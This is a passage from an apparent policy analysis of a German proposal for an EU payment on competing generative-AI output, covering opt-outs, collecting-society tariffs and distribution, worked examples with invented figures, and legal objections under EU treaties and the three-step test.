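Only rights holders who make their works available for AI training free of charge would get a share of the output payment. Those who object could still negotiate their own licences with AI companies. An author would therefore have to choose between a licence fee and a share of the output payment, whereas she could receive both under Initiative Urheberrecht's opt-in model.

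The proposal would require anyone who offers a model on the EU market to show that the model complies with EU copyright law, wherever it was trained. This goes further than the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy, because rights holders would no longer have to collect the evidence themselves.

It is unclear what would count as proof, or what would happen to a provider that could not supply it. One possible consequence is the presumption of use that the European Parliament called for. GEMA had suggested such a presumption to the German parliament in February and said that France was moving towards a similar rule.

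The wording also poses a legal difficulty, because a developer that trained its model in the United States could argue that it had broken no EU rule. The new duty would therefore have to treat foreign training as if it took place in the EU. The right to object depends on this treatment, since a music publisher can sell a training licence only if developers that refuse to buy one must leave its songs out.

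The government wants to make it easier for rights holders to opt out of AI training and to check whether developers have complied. To check whether a developer used a particular picture, a photographer would need a searchable record of the works used in training, which the AI Act's summaries of training data do not provide.

Collecting societies would need the same record of opt-outs as developers to know whom not to pay. If the two groups used different lists, a photographer could lose her share of the payments while developers kept using her pictures.

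A separate part of the position deals with the visitors and income that news publishers lose to AI search summaries. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* summarises the government's aim as better protection for media companies. According to KIberblick, the government asked for a review of whether EU copyright law has gaps in this area and whether publishers can enforce the press publishers' right.

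The 2019 directive gave news publishers the right to control how online services use their articles for two years after publication, except for links and very short extracts. Copyright does not protect the facts in an article, so a publisher may have no claim against an AI summary that reports them in new words, and better enforcement would not help.

The general payment might not help either. Search summaries use articles that the system retrieves when someone asks a question, but rights holders get a share of the payment only if they permit training. A newspaper that refused training could therefore lose readers to these summaries and receive nothing from the collecting society.

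The government cautioned that new rules could make base models more expensive or less available. Neither KIberblick nor Schwarzkopp reports which rules it meant. The government seems less likely to have meant the payment, because that would apply to services that generate competing content.

The duty to prove compliance would apply to anyone offering a model in the EU, perhaps including developers that give their models away and earn nothing from them. An exemption for open base models, which de la Durantaye wanted to encourage, would address the government's concern, but it would also make the opt-out hardest to check for models that anyone can download and build on.

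### Three rights holders and their choices

The following three rights holders and all the amounts are invented. They assume that the German terms have become law as reported.

A crime writer has published eight novels, and no AI company has ever contacted her. She leaves her books open to training and receives €400 a year through VG Wort. Under the current text-and-data-mining exception, she would get nothing for the same permission.

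But she may be giving up more than she realises. If "training" includes fine-tuning, a company could fine-tune a model on her eight novels and sell a service that writes crime stories in her style, without asking her. In the reader experiment, experts preferred AI passages only after such fine-tuning. A developer might pay well to fine-tune a model on her books, even if it would never pay for them as a tiny part of a general dataset. She would do better if the law let her allow general training but keep control over fine-tuning.

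Suppose a music publisher controls 20,000 songs and could expect €200,000 a year from the collecting society. A company that runs a song generator offers it €500,000 for a licence, so the publisher opts out and accepts. It gains €300,000 and can also set conditions, such as barring users from requesting songs in the style of a named artist.

Warner Music's agreement with Suno and Universal Music's agreement with Udio also settled lawsuits, according to the articles Schwarzkopp links to. A company that can afford to sue in the United States has a stronger bargaining position than a small publisher.

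Many publishers could not make this choice alone, because they have transferred the relevant rights to GEMA. The Munich regional court's judgment in the Suno case, LG München I (2026), quotes agreements in which composers and publishers transfer to GEMA the exclusive right to use their music in AI systems, for both training and output. A publisher that has signed such an agreement can no longer license those uses itself.

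GEMA has opted out for its entire repertoire, so under the reported terms its members would get no share of the new payment unless GEMA withdrew the opt-out for at least some of them. GEMA called for payment on output, but to collect it for its members, it would have to give up the opt-out, its main bargaining tool, or let each member decide whether to opt out.

The third rights holder is a photographer who shows 6,000 pictures on her website. She opts out because she does not want her work to train image generators. She also hopes to sell a licence to a developer that asks, but none does. She receives nothing, while a colleague with a similar portfolio who does not opt out receives €150 a year.

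Image generators compete equally with a photographer who opted out of AI training and a colleague who didn't. If the payment compensates for competition, as in Drexl's model, there is no good reason to exclude the photographer who opted out. If it pays for training, excluding her makes sense, because only her colleague allowed developers to train on their work. The German proposal uses competition to decide when providers pay and permission for training to decide who gets the money, so it mixes the two justifications.

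Under the proposal, the photographer would also lose €150 a year by opting out, whereas today she loses no payment by objecting. KIberblick interprets this as a deliberate attempt by the government to make the shared payment attractive to small rights holders who will never negotiate with an AI company. People who object on principle would lose the payment too, though with amounts this small many might not mind.

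### How valuable catalogues could leave the pool

The publisher's decision also affects the rights holders who stay in the pool and share the output payment. Suppose there are only five music catalogues, which their owners could license for €50, €40, €30, €20 and €10 million a year. Providers pay the combined licence value of the catalogues in the pool, and the collecting society divides the payment equally. Each owner leaves if a licence would bring in more than an equal share.

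| Catalogues in the pool, by licence value (€ million) | Total payment (€ million) | Equal share (€ million) | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 150 | 30 | The owners of the 50 and 40 catalogues |
| 30, 20, 10 | 60 | 20 | The owner of the 30 catalogue |
| 20, 10 | 30 | 15 | The owner of the 20 catalogue |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Each time an owner leaves, the average value of what remains falls, which gives the next owner a reason to leave. Economists call this adverse selection. It also occurs in health insurance, when healthy people drop out because the premium is too high for them and the premium then rises for everyone else.

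The result changes if providers owe €150 million no matter how many catalogues remain. After the owners of the two most valuable catalogues leave, the other three owners receive €50 million each and have no reason to leave. But providers then pay €90 million for licences on top of the €150 million, so they will probably demand a deduction.

If lawmakers let AI providers subtract the licence fees, €60 million is left for three owners, or €20 million each. The owner of the €30 million catalogue then leaves, and the pool shrinks as in the table. De la Durantaye wanted payment for output only where no paid licence exists, which could have a similar effect, depending on how the law calculates the reduction. The press reports do not mention whether the German model includes such a deduction.

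In practice, the pool would probably not empty this completely. Collecting societies can pay more to rights holders whose works people use more. If each owner's share matched the value of their catalogue, none of the five would gain by leaving. Licences are also uncertain, as the photographer found, and cost money to negotiate, so many owners would accept a somewhat lower but reliable payment.

The owners of some of the most valuable catalogues would probably still leave the pool, because they get the best licensing offers. The pool would then mainly serve rights holders who get few or no offers. That may be what the government wants, but it makes the exchange less attractive to developers, who would pay for output and still have to license the works they want most. An easier opt-out would lead owners to leave sooner unless the payment were high enough to keep them in.

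### What the terms leave open

The press reports don't define "compete", although the duty to pay depends on it. Lawmakers could adopt Senftleben's test of whether the output would be original enough for copyright. Or they could use an economic test, under which output competes if it replaces something people would otherwise have bought. A song that a father generates for his daughter's birthday would probably pass the originality test, but it would fail the economic one if he would never have paid a songwriter.

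It is also unclear whether someone has to judge each output or whether a provider owes a lump sum once its system can produce competing content, as in Senftleben's model.

Code and business text are the hardest cases for either test. According to KIberblick, advertising copy and generated images would probably count as competing content, but it is completely unclear whether code or a list of software test cases would. Copyright protects computer programs, so generated code could pass the originality test. But programmers in Germany have no established collecting society, so there might be no obvious way to pay them for code. If lawmakers excluded code, a provider that sells one subscription for every purpose would need a way to separate its code revenue from the rest.

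Calculating a "fair share" requires a percentage and an amount to apply it to. Suppose an advertising agency pays €20 a month for an image generator and saves €2,000 in photographers' fees. The value created could mean the provider's €20 in revenue or its profit after computing costs, or it could also include the agency's savings. A five percent share would be €1 of the revenue but €100 of the savings. A share of profit could be zero if the provider sells below cost to win customers. None of these amounts measures the photographers' loss, even though the duty to pay depends on competition with their work.

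The terms also leave unclear whether rights holders make a work available simply by not objecting to its use. If they do, as under the text-and-data-mining exception, millions of people who have posted a text or picture online could qualify for payment, and most of them have never heard of VG Wort. Requiring them to register would make the money easier to distribute, but developers could then train free of charge on the works of those who do not register.

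The press reports do not explain what happens when rights holders opt out after developers have already used their works. Suppose the photographer opts out in 2032, but a 2024 model trained on her pictures still generates images in Munich. If her share ends when she opts out, the provider continues to benefit from her pictures without paying her. If it continues until the provider retires the model, someone has to know which models were trained on her pictures. The reports also do not explain whether the payment would settle claims over past copying, or whether a rights holder who has opted out could return if no buyer appears.

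The reported terms require companies that offer a service to pay, but leave open who pays when there is no service provider. For example, a design studio can download an open image model and run it on its own computers. Its pictures compete with those of human illustrators just as much as pictures from an online service do. Charging the studio would cover such cases, but it would require monitoring many small businesses instead of a few large providers.

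The press reports do not reveal who decides when an author and a publisher disagree. A novelist may want the yearly payment while her publisher wants to license its whole list to an AI company. Their contract would normally determine who holds the right, but a contract from 1995 will not mention AI training. If the publisher can opt out for both of them, she loses her share of the pool and may depend on the publisher for part of the licence fee. The publisher, however, cannot offer a developer its complete list if she can stay in against its wishes.

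Co-authors can also make different arrangements. According to LG München I, GEMA had no supplementary AI agreement with one composer in the Suno case, while two co-authors, Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd, gave it a separate authorisation in early 2026. The singer and record label also hold their own rights in a recorded song. If the composer allows training and the label refuses, the exception does not allow a developer to copy the recording. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the composer still gets a share for a permission the developer cannot use.

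## How collecting societies would set, collect and share out the money

As reported, the German proposal includes no rate for the output payment, no method for dividing the money and no body to settle disputes. The arrangements would probably draw on the law that already governs collecting societies, the existing charge on copying devices and the licence that GEMA offers AI companies.

### The rules societies already follow

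The European Union's *Directive 2014/26/EU* (2014) sets minimum standards for collecting societies. Before it, national rules differed widely, some societies managed their income poorly, and rights holders, especially foreign ones, found it hard to exercise their rights. The directive requires transparent accounts and gives members a vote on the main decisions. It lets each member state decide whether certain claims can be enforced only through a society.

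In Germany, the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on the Management of Copyright and Related Rights by Collecting Societies* (2016), usually known as the Collecting Societies Act, puts the directive into practice. A society must manage the rights of any rights holder in its field who asks, unless it has objective reasons to refuse. It may deduct only its documented costs and must normally pay out income within nine months of the end of the financial year.

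Members can also take back their rights. A society can require up to six months' notice and may delay the withdrawal until the end of its financial year. A music publisher that has transferred its AI rights to GEMA, for example, could withdraw them and negotiate alone.

The German Patent and Trade Mark Office authorises and supervises the collecting societies. It can demand their books, attend their meetings and close down a society that keeps breaking the rules despite a warning. Bitkom's *Evaluierung des Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetzes* (2026), a statement by Germany's digital industry association, criticises the office for usually acting only after someone objects. Bitkom wants the office to check new tariffs before they apply and suspend obviously unreasonable ones.

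### How a tariff comes about

A society has to publish a tariff for each kind of use. As a rule, the tariff should reflect the financial benefit the user gets, and the society must consider how much the protected works contribute to the user's overall activity. It must also offer industry associations a contract on reasonable terms. If the two sides agree on a rate, that rate becomes the tariff.

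If the two sides disagree, either can go to the Arbitration Board at the Patent and Trade Mark Office. The board's members are qualified as judges and have a year to propose a settlement, or longer if all parties agree. The proposal becomes binding unless one side objects within a month, in which case the dispute can go to court. Cases about device charges and industry-wide contracts go to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the losing side can appeal on points of law to the Federal Court of Justice.

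Staats expected societies to set his proposed payment for output in this way, but he wanted legislators to lay down at least the criteria. Without them, the Arbitration Board would have to define competing output and revenue before it could judge whether a percentage was fair.

A company that disputes a licence fee can use the works immediately if it pays the part it accepts and either deposits the rest or pays it under reserve. Bitkom argues that new tariffs are often well above the amount finally agreed or set, so companies have large sums tied up for years. It wants the Arbitration Board to be able to reduce the deposit.

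That rule applies to companies that need permission. Under the German proposal, a provider would not need permission to generate output that copies nothing, so it could keep selling its service while withholding the disputed money. The law on copying devices deals with this problem by letting the Arbitration Board order manufacturers to provide security. Bitkom wants to abolish this power or limit it to companies that may really be unable to pay.

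Suppose a society demands €10 million a year, a provider accepts €2 million, and after five years a court sets the amount at €5 million a year. If the provider doesn't have to deposit the disputed amount, authors wait up to five years for €15 million. If it has to deposit all of it, it will have deposited €40 million by the end and gets €25 million back.

### The charge on copying devices

The closest precedent is the private-copying charge on copiers, phones and other devices. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that compensation for private copying must reflect the harm it causes to rights holders. Nobody can measure this harm for each phone, so German law bases the charge on how much people actually use a type of device for copying. The charge must also be in reasonable proportion to the price of the device.

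The Munich Higher Regional Court applied the charge to smartwatches in *Urheberrechtliche Vergütungspflicht für Smartwatches* (2025). It considered how people usually use this type of device, and applied the charge even though owners pair the watches with phones that already carry one.

A payment for AI output could work similarly. If a survey found that people use a chatbot for stories and poems in 10 percent of cases, the tariff could apply to 10 percent of the provider's revenue. But the survey would not measure how much this use harms rights holders.

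The charge has also led to long disputes. A case about printers sold from 2001 onwards went through Germany's two highest courts for such matters and the EU's Court of Justice before the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2014 that the charge applied. In *Vergütungspflicht für USB-Sticks und Speicherkarten* (2020), the Munich court (OLG München) held that an existing contract on blank CDs and DVDs could serve as a guide to the rate for USB sticks and memory cards. A first agreement with one kind of AI provider might therefore later influence the rates for other kinds.

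Nine German societies, including GEMA and VG Wort, collect the charge for audio and video copying through a joint body called ZPÜ. According to ZPÜ's *Transparenzbericht 2025*, courts now treat rates agreed with industry associations as evidence of what is reasonable, even for companies that did not sign. Manufacturers and importers can try to show that the rates are not reasonable, but none has succeeded so far.

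In January 2026, the EU's Court of Justice also confirmed that member states can apply the charge to devices sold to businesses, but only if there are practical obstacles to collecting it another way and sellers can get an exemption without excessive difficulty. A law on AI output could similarly presume that a general chatbot produces competing content and let a provider prove that a business customer uses it only to sort invoices.

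ZPÜ earned €199.1 million from the charge in 2025, up from €182.1 million in 2024. Phones brought in €77.0 million, computers and disc burners €57.4 million, and tablets €42.2 million. About €10 million of the 2025 income was for earlier periods. ZPÜ's costs were 4.1 percent of its income from the charge, and it paid €199.0 million to the nine societies during the year.

Each society then deducts its own costs before paying its rights holders. GEMA's *Auf einen Blick* shows that it received €53.5 million from statutory remuneration claims in 2025, about 4 percent of its €1.34 billion total income. VG Wort's *Geschäftsbericht 2024* reports that income from the device charge for audio and audiovisual works fell from €25.1 million in 2023 to €17.7 million in 2024. VG Wort also received €72.8 million for the copying of texts in 2023. These amounts partly overlap with ZPÜ's total, so adding them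 to it would count some of the money twice.

### GEMA's licence for generative AI

GEMA introduced its own licence for generative AI in September 2024. GEMA's *Two components* explains that a provider would pay 30 percent of the net income from its model or system, including subscription fees. A service with little or no income would still owe a minimum fee based on how much output it generates.

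GEMA's licence applies to every provider of generative AI on the German market, wherever it trained its model. In its AI charter, GEMA (2024) also argued that payment should take account of competition with human works. The German proposal has both features.

A second component covers what customers later do with the music. For example, if a shop plays AI songs in the background, GEMA wants at least the share it would receive for music made entirely by people. The German proposal, as reported, would charge only providers.

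GEMA's rate of 30 percent of net income is a high benchmark for an output payment because it also covers permission to train on GEMA's repertoire, which GEMA can refuse to give. The rate covers only composers, lyricists and music publishers. Performers and record producers have separate rights, and they receive half of the music share of the device charge. If they also asked for 30 percent, a song generator would owe 60 percent of its net income.

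It is not clear that large providers would accept GEMA's 30 percent rate. No large music-generation company has accepted it yet, and no court has approved it. GEMA says it offered the licence to OpenAI, which was unwilling to accept this or any other licensing model (Music Business Worldwide, *GEMA wins landmark ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT’s use of song lyrics*). In July 2026, the law firm SZA (2026) announced GEMA's first licence for AI training data. It went to Klangio, whose software turns recordings into sheet music and so does not compete with songwriters.

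### What one writer might receive

The German proposal contains no figures, so the following example uses invented ones:

- A provider earns €500 million a year in the EU.
- Competing output accounts for 40 percent of this revenue, or €200 million.
- The rate is 5 percent, so the provider owes €10 million.
- Administration takes 10 percent, which leaves €9 million.
- Half of the remaining money, €4.5 million, is for texts.
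- The societies divide it equally among 300,000 people.

Each person receives €15 a year. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed assumption | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| None | €15.00 |
| Ten providers of the same size pay | €150.00 |
| Competing output accounts for 80 percent of revenue | €30.00 |
| The rate is 30 percent, as in GEMA's licence | €90.00 |
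| The rate is 1 percent | €3.00 |
| Administration takes 17.6 percent | €13.73 |
| A quarter of the money is for texts | €7.50 |
| Three million people share the money for texts | €1.50 |

The 17.6 percent is the total deducted from the payment when ZPÜ takes 4.1 percent for its costs and GEMA then takes its overall rate of 14.1 percent from the remainder. Even this higher deduction costs each writer only €1.27, so efficient administration cannot make up for a low payment rate or a small revenue base.

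The number of recipients matters much more. If many of the people who post texts online registered with a society, each payment could be hardly worth transferring. Under an equal split, providers would need combined EU revenue of about €13.3 billion for the crime writer in the earlier example to receive €400.

Collecting societies are also unlikely to pay every writer the same amount. A society could pay more for a novel than for a short article, or more to someone who publishes every year. If the average payment were €15, some writers could get €200 and many others €2.

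### Sharing money without knowing whose works count

When a radio station reports the songs it has played, GEMA can tell which composers should share the station's fee. An AI provider could report how many songs its system generated, but that wouldn't show whose music the system was trained on. GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, said in ZEVEDI's podcast *Generative KI und die Musikbranche* that GEMA doesn't know whose work is in the training data. He said the services themselves have said they took everything they could find on the internet.

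The device charge shows how societies divide money in such a situation. ZPÜ has commissioned 13 large surveys since 2008 to estimate how many songs, films, texts and other works people copy on each kind of device. More than 16,000 people took part in the 2018 survey, which covered 19 products.

ZPÜ then has to compare different types of work. It counts a song as 3.5 minutes and a feature film as 120, and multiplies the length by a factor for the value of each minute. That factor reflects production costs, economic harm, cultural considerations and the number of people involved. Texts and images have no playing time, so ZPÜ weights the number of copies instead.

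For most types of work, half the money goes to authors, a quarter to performers and a quarter to producers or event organisers. Each society then divides its share among its rights holders. The following shares apply to phones and computers sold since 2018.

| Society | Mainly represents | Share of income from phones | Share of income from computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA | Composers, lyricists and music publishers | 32.5% | 21.6% |
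| GVL | Performers and record producers | 36.4% | 27.2% |
| VG Wort | Authors and publishers of texts | 10.4% | 21.7% |
| VG Bild-Kunst | Visual artists and some film authors | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Five film societies together | Mostly film producers | 9.1% | 18.9% |

For AI, providers' records could replace some of the surveys, because a provider can count how many texts, songs and images its system generates. The societies would still have to decide how much each type is worth. Suppose a service generates 90 million texts and 10 million songs. If one song counts as much as nine texts, writers and musicians each get half the money. If every item counts the same, writers get 90 percent.

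Providers would first have to hand over these records. The existing duty to report usage covers licensed uses and certain claims against online platforms, so a new claim against AI providers would need its own reporting rule. ZPÜ often has to estimate its income from the device charge. When it closed its accounts, manufacturers had not yet reported their sales for the second half of 2025, so €104.1 million of that income was estimated.

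Some rights holders also criticise flat distribution. VUT (2026), the German association of independent music companies, objects to a plan to pay performers for streaming directly through GVL. It says GVL would pool the money with other income and distribute it under its own plan, instead of passing on the money for each stream to the performer. The independent companies currently pay their artists themselves, so they would lose control over some of the money. Their objection is weaker for AI output, because there is usually no record of which artist a generated song draws on.

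The Swedish music society STIM has tried a more precise method. Its licence for a company that generates music relies on software that estimates which works influenced an output (Desmarais, 2025, *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*). Such estimates are easier to make for a system trained on a known, licensed catalogue than for a general chatbot trained on much of the web. Lawmakers would also have to trust the software, since nobody can listen to a song and check whether one composer contributed 2 percent of it or 4 percent.

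The members' assembly normally decides on a society's distribution plan, and the law forbids arbitrary distribution. Rights holders whom the society represents but who are not full members can elect delegates to vote on the plan. Young authors who have not yet registered have no vote, although a rule that rewards past publications would affect them most.

### Authors and publishers

In 2016, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort could not give publishers a fixed share of authors' statutory payments. VG Wort then had to claim money back from publishers. The 2019 copyright directive allowed member states to give publishers a share again, and Germany did so in 2021.

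Under the current rules, authors receive at least two thirds of the shared income unless the society decides otherwise. In the worked example, a writer who has to share the payment with a publisher would keep €10 of the €15, and the publisher would get €5.

These rules might not cover a payment for AI output, because the 2019 directive refers to compensation for using a work under a copyright exception, and much AI output does not use any particular work in the legal sense. If publishers are to share in the payment, lawmakers should write that into the new law, or the dispute that ended in 2016 could start again. If lawmakers want to protect authors, they could also remove the societies' power to give authors less than two thirds.

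### Non-members and foreign rights holders

When a society collects the device charge, the law presumes that it acts for all rights holders, including those who have never joined, so it does not have to prove whose rights it represents. In return, the society must protect the manufacturer from claims by non-members.

The presumption that a collecting society represents all rights holders applies only to claims that the law lists, so lawmakers would have to add the output payment to that list. They would also have to change the rule, because the German proposal excludes rights holders who object to training. Otherwise, a provider would pay as if the society represented everyone, including authors who had sold the provider a licence themselves.

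A novelist who has never joined VG Wort might still be entitled to a share if she has not objected. The society must search for people it owes money but cannot locate. After three years, it can treat their money as impossible to distribute. Its members set the general rules for using such money, so they control more of it when fewer people register.

Foreign rights holders usually receive money through agreements between societies. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* states that GEMA has about 100,000 members and represents more than two million rights owners worldwide. The European Union's *Directive 2014/26/EU* (2014) forbids a society from treating rights holders it represents under such agreements worse than others when it sets tariffs, deducts fees or distributes money.

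If American authors are entitled to the output payment, VG Wort could not simply pay them a lower rate. If half of the €4.5 million for texts went to authors outside the EU, the 300,000 recipients in the example would get only €7.50 each from the other half. German authors would get nothing comparable from countries without an output payment. Lawmakers could restrict the claim to European works, but then rights holders would receive nothing for much of the material that developers train on.

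### Countries and professions without a strong society

The visual arts society VG Bild-Kunst earned €66.1 million in 2024, while the music society GEMA earned about 20 times as much. Image generators may compete with illustrators as much as song generators compete with composers, but GEMA can spend far more on surveys and lawsuits. If the societies negotiate shares among themselves, a small society will find it harder to challenge an unfavourable result.

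Programmers have no established collecting society. If code counts as competing output, they could found one, but it would need authorisation, a three-year business plan and enough members to manage their rights effectively. Until then, lawmakers would have to leave code out, give the money to another body or make providers pay into a reserve.

The same gap can exist between countries. Under EU law, a poet whose country has no society for texts can choose one in another member state, provided that society already manages the kind of right concerned. But someone still has to collect the money for AI use in her own country. If each member state collected separately, a country with 1 percent of the provider's EU revenue would receive €100,000 for all kinds of works in the worked example, before costs.

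A joint European collection body could send each provider one bill and then divide the money among national societies, much as ZPÜ does in Germany. Small countries would not need their own collection system, but their authors' payments would depend on a formula over which larger societies would probably have the most influence. The formula could be based on each country's AI use, its number of authors or the number of works available in its language, and each measure would favour different countries.

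### The societies' own interest

The societies would benefit from the payment they called for, as KIberblick noted. In the worked example, they would get €1 million a year from a single provider to cover administration. The law limits deductions to documented costs, so they may not keep this money as profit. But the payment would still give them larger budgets, more staff and more influence, and bring in money for the members who control them.

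The societies also have reason to look for new income. VG Bild-Kunst's income from private copying fell by €4.3 million in 2024, and VG Wort's audio and audiovisual income from the device charge fell by almost 30 percent. Bitkom's *Reform des Vergütungssystems für gesetzlich erlaubte Vervielfältigungen nach §§ 54 ff. UrhG* (2024) describes the charge as a stopgap from the 1960s that covers more and more products, although people make fewer private copies now that streaming is common. ZPÜ's income rose in 2025, so income from the charge is not falling steadily, but the societies cannot count on it to grow.

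GEMA says individuals cannot bargain with AI companies. In its AI charter, it argues that unequal bargaining power hurts small companies and individuals, and calls for stronger collective negotiation. Staats made a similar point and added that even collecting societies face companies with great market power.

GEMA's experience supports this. If OpenAI can turn down a licence from a society with more than 100,000 members, a single lyricist has little chance of persuading it to take one. Senftleben also argued that societies already have experience with complicated distribution, and that a large publisher would face much the same problem dividing one AI licence fee among thousands of authors.

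This is a good reason to collect the money jointly, but it is not a basis for deciding what rate is fair or how much the societies should deduct. Lawmakers could limit the societies' influence by letting someone else propose the first rate. Bitkom wants an independent commission to recommend tariffs for copying devices based on neutral surveys, which the societies would pay for. Bitkom represents companies that would rather pay less, so its plan is not neutral either. But a commission that neither side controls could also propose a rate for AI output, while the societies continued to collect the money.

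## Legal, trade and cost objections to paying for output

One objection to the German proposal is that nobody should have to pay rights holders for content that copies nothing. This is an objection to the principle, so no wording can remove it. Careful drafting could meet most of the objections about legal form, international copyright tests, double payment and the burden on small developers. It can reduce the risks involving trade disputes and foreign providers, but not eliminate them.

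### Paying for content that copies nothing

Copyright does not protect style. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar limit to music, in a case about a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk song. It held that a musician who alters a sample until listeners can no longer recognise it does not reproduce the recording, so the musician may use it without paying. The German proposal would make an AI provider pay for a song even if it contains no sounds from anyone's recording.

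In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the same court, made a comparable distinction for AI in a non-binding opinion. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, had sued Google because its Gemini chatbot looks up news articles and uses them in its answers. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), this is the first case on generative AI to reach the court. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar thought an answer could infringe the press publishers' right if it closely follows an article's phrasing and lets readers skip the original. The facts in the article remain free to use.

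Critics can also appeal to freedom of expression. Senftleben cites the legal scholar Viktoria Kraetzig, who argues that generative AI gives people new ways to express themselves and that its output belongs to everyone if no human added anything creative. A charge would make this material more expensive to produce.

Supporters have two replies. The first is that the payment is a delayed fee for a permitted use, the copying of works in training, much as a novelist can be paid for her book through royalties on future sales instead of an advance. This argument works if the developer copied the works in the EU. If it copied them in Virginia and US law allowed it, EU law granted no permission that the provider could owe a fee for.

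The second reply is to drop the link to copying and create a separate claim to payment, as Drexl proposed. He saw a legal reason for this in a 2011 judgment on football broadcasts, where the Court of Justice required licence fees to bear a reasonable relation to the economic value of the use. He concluded from this that an ordinary licence fee could cover only output that reproduces a work.

EU law already gives artists a resale right. When an auction house resells an original painting, the painter receives a percentage of the price, even though the sale involves no copying and the painter cannot forbid it. The right is therefore a good precedent for requiring payment without copying. But it always concerns a particular painting by a particular artist, which makes it a poor precedent for payments that are not tied to a specific work.

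The objection therefore refutes the argument that authors are already entitled to payment for all AI output. Lawmakers could still create a new entitlement, but they would have to defend it as a fair way to share revenue, because the provider has often taken nothing that copyright protects.

A separate claim can also apply to AI providers alone. If courts instead extended existing law to treat imitation of style as infringement, a crime writer influenced by Agatha Christie could be liable too. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the Court of Justice to be cautious in the Like Company case, where it could develop an infringement test for AI output.

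### A copyright claim, a charge or a tax

Schwarzkopp calls the German model a remuneration claim, while de la Durantaye used the word *Abgabe*, a charge imposed by the state, for her own proposal. The choice between the two affects how many governments have to agree, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power.

| Legal form | Who receives the money | Probable treaty basis | Vote in the Council |
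|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright claim | Rights holders, through collecting societies | Internal market (Article 114) | Qualified majority |
| Charge for a cultural fund | The fund, which awards grants | Open to dispute, because the EU may support culture but not harmonise national cultural laws | Qualified majority, if the internal market is a valid basis |
| Tax | The public budget | Taxation (Articles 113 or 115) | Unanimity |

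Opponents can argue that the output payment is in effect a tax, because a provider would pay a percentage of its revenue whether or not it used a given author's work. Article 114 expressly excludes tax measures. If the Court of Justice accepted the argument, a single government, such as one that hosts the European headquarters of large technology companies, could block the payment.

The best answer is that the money would belong to private rights holders and never enter a public budget. The EU has used its internal market powers for similar claims, including the resale right and the fee for playing records on the radio. In 2016, the Court of Justice treated an Austrian collecting society's claim against Amazon over the private-copying charge as a civil claim similar to one for damages.

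The payment is harder to challenge if it stays close to this pattern. Reserving the money for rights holders who permit training helps, because each recipient then gives something in return. A charge to support human creativity in general, which is how de la Durantaye described hers, is easier to attack as cultural policy or taxation.

Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on AI and copyright, at first proposed an interim flat fee of 5 to 7 percent of global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* objected that he had not said whose revenue he meant or which activities it should come from. At 5 percent of global revenue, a provider that earns €10 billion worldwide, including €500 million in the EU, would owe €500 million, all of its EU revenue. It would owe €25 million if the same rate applied only to EU revenue.

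Article 114 also requires a real market problem, such as national laws that differ, or are likely to differ, in ways that hinder trade. The Council of the EU found that member states approach AI and copyright very differently, but that does not mean their laws differ yet. Senftleben argued, however, that national legislatures are already free to introduce a payment for output, because EU law regulates only the use of works in training. If several countries did so with different rates and definitions, the case for a common EU rule would be much stronger.

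Germany's model could conflict with EU law if Germany adopted it before the EU did. Paying only rights holders who allow free training looks like compensation for text and data mining, and in 2021 the German government doubted that EU law allowed member states to require such compensation. A national law would be safer without that condition, but rights holders could then claim a share even if they refused to allow free training.

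### Does free training with a pooled payment pass the three-step test?

The three-step test comes from international treaties. In 2000, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel applied it to a US exemption that let many bars, restaurants and shops play music from radio and television without paying composers. The EU had brought the complaint, and the panel found that the exemption failed all three steps.

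In the German proposal, the test applies to the free use of works for training, because that use takes away rights holders' control over copying. The test does not apply to output that copies nothing, because such output needs no copyright exception.

**The exception must cover only certain special cases.** The WTO panel required exceptions to be clearly defined and narrow, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. The US exemption it reviewed covered a large majority of bars and restaurants and almost half of all shops. An exception for AI training could be far broader, reaching nearly every work on the internet. But the private-copying exception also affects an enormous number of works and has survived. The article therefore treats a precise definition of the permitted purpose as more important than the number of works.

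**The exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work.** It does if the free use competes with the ways rights holders normally earn money from the work. An exception that fails this condition cannot be saved by paying them. Critics can point to a growing market in training licences, with more than 79 agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to a British Film Institute study cited by Wolters Kluwer. Supporters can reply that one novel in a huge dataset earns so little that free training hardly affects its normal exploitation, and that rights holders who opt out can still sell licences if they find a buyer.

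Opponents might add that AI novels displace those written by humans. Senftleben answered that imitating ideas and style does not conflict with normal exploitation under the second step of the three-step test, because copyright never gave authors control over such competition. He would count the lost sales under the third step instead.

**The exception must not unreasonably prejudice rights holders' legitimate interests.** Payment can reduce the harm enough for an exception to pass this step, so whether the exception is lawful can depend on the amount. A writer who loses €5,000 a year to AI-generated books and receives €15 from a collecting society still bears almost the entire loss.

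Wolters Kluwer also warns that a compulsory licence risks failing the test, however much it pays, if authors cannot exclude uses to which they object. The German proposal avoids this problem as long as developers respect opt-outs. Because it combines payment with a right to refuse, it is easier to defend on paper than a compulsory licence, which gives authors no right to refuse, or the current exception, which does not pay them.

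In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) went further and found that even the existing unpaid exception passes the test for training language models. He offered this only as an alternative view. He had advised the court to reject the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

If the court adopts his view, the German scheme should also pass the test, because it adds payment to an exception that is already lawful. But supporters would then find it hard to maintain Senftleben's suggestion that the test itself could justify payment for output, since training would be acceptable without payment.

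*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) counts 34 market assumptions in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, but no competition authority has found that they can. If publishers cannot realistically refuse, for instance because they depend on Google for readers, an opt-out protects them less than it seems to, and payment matters more.

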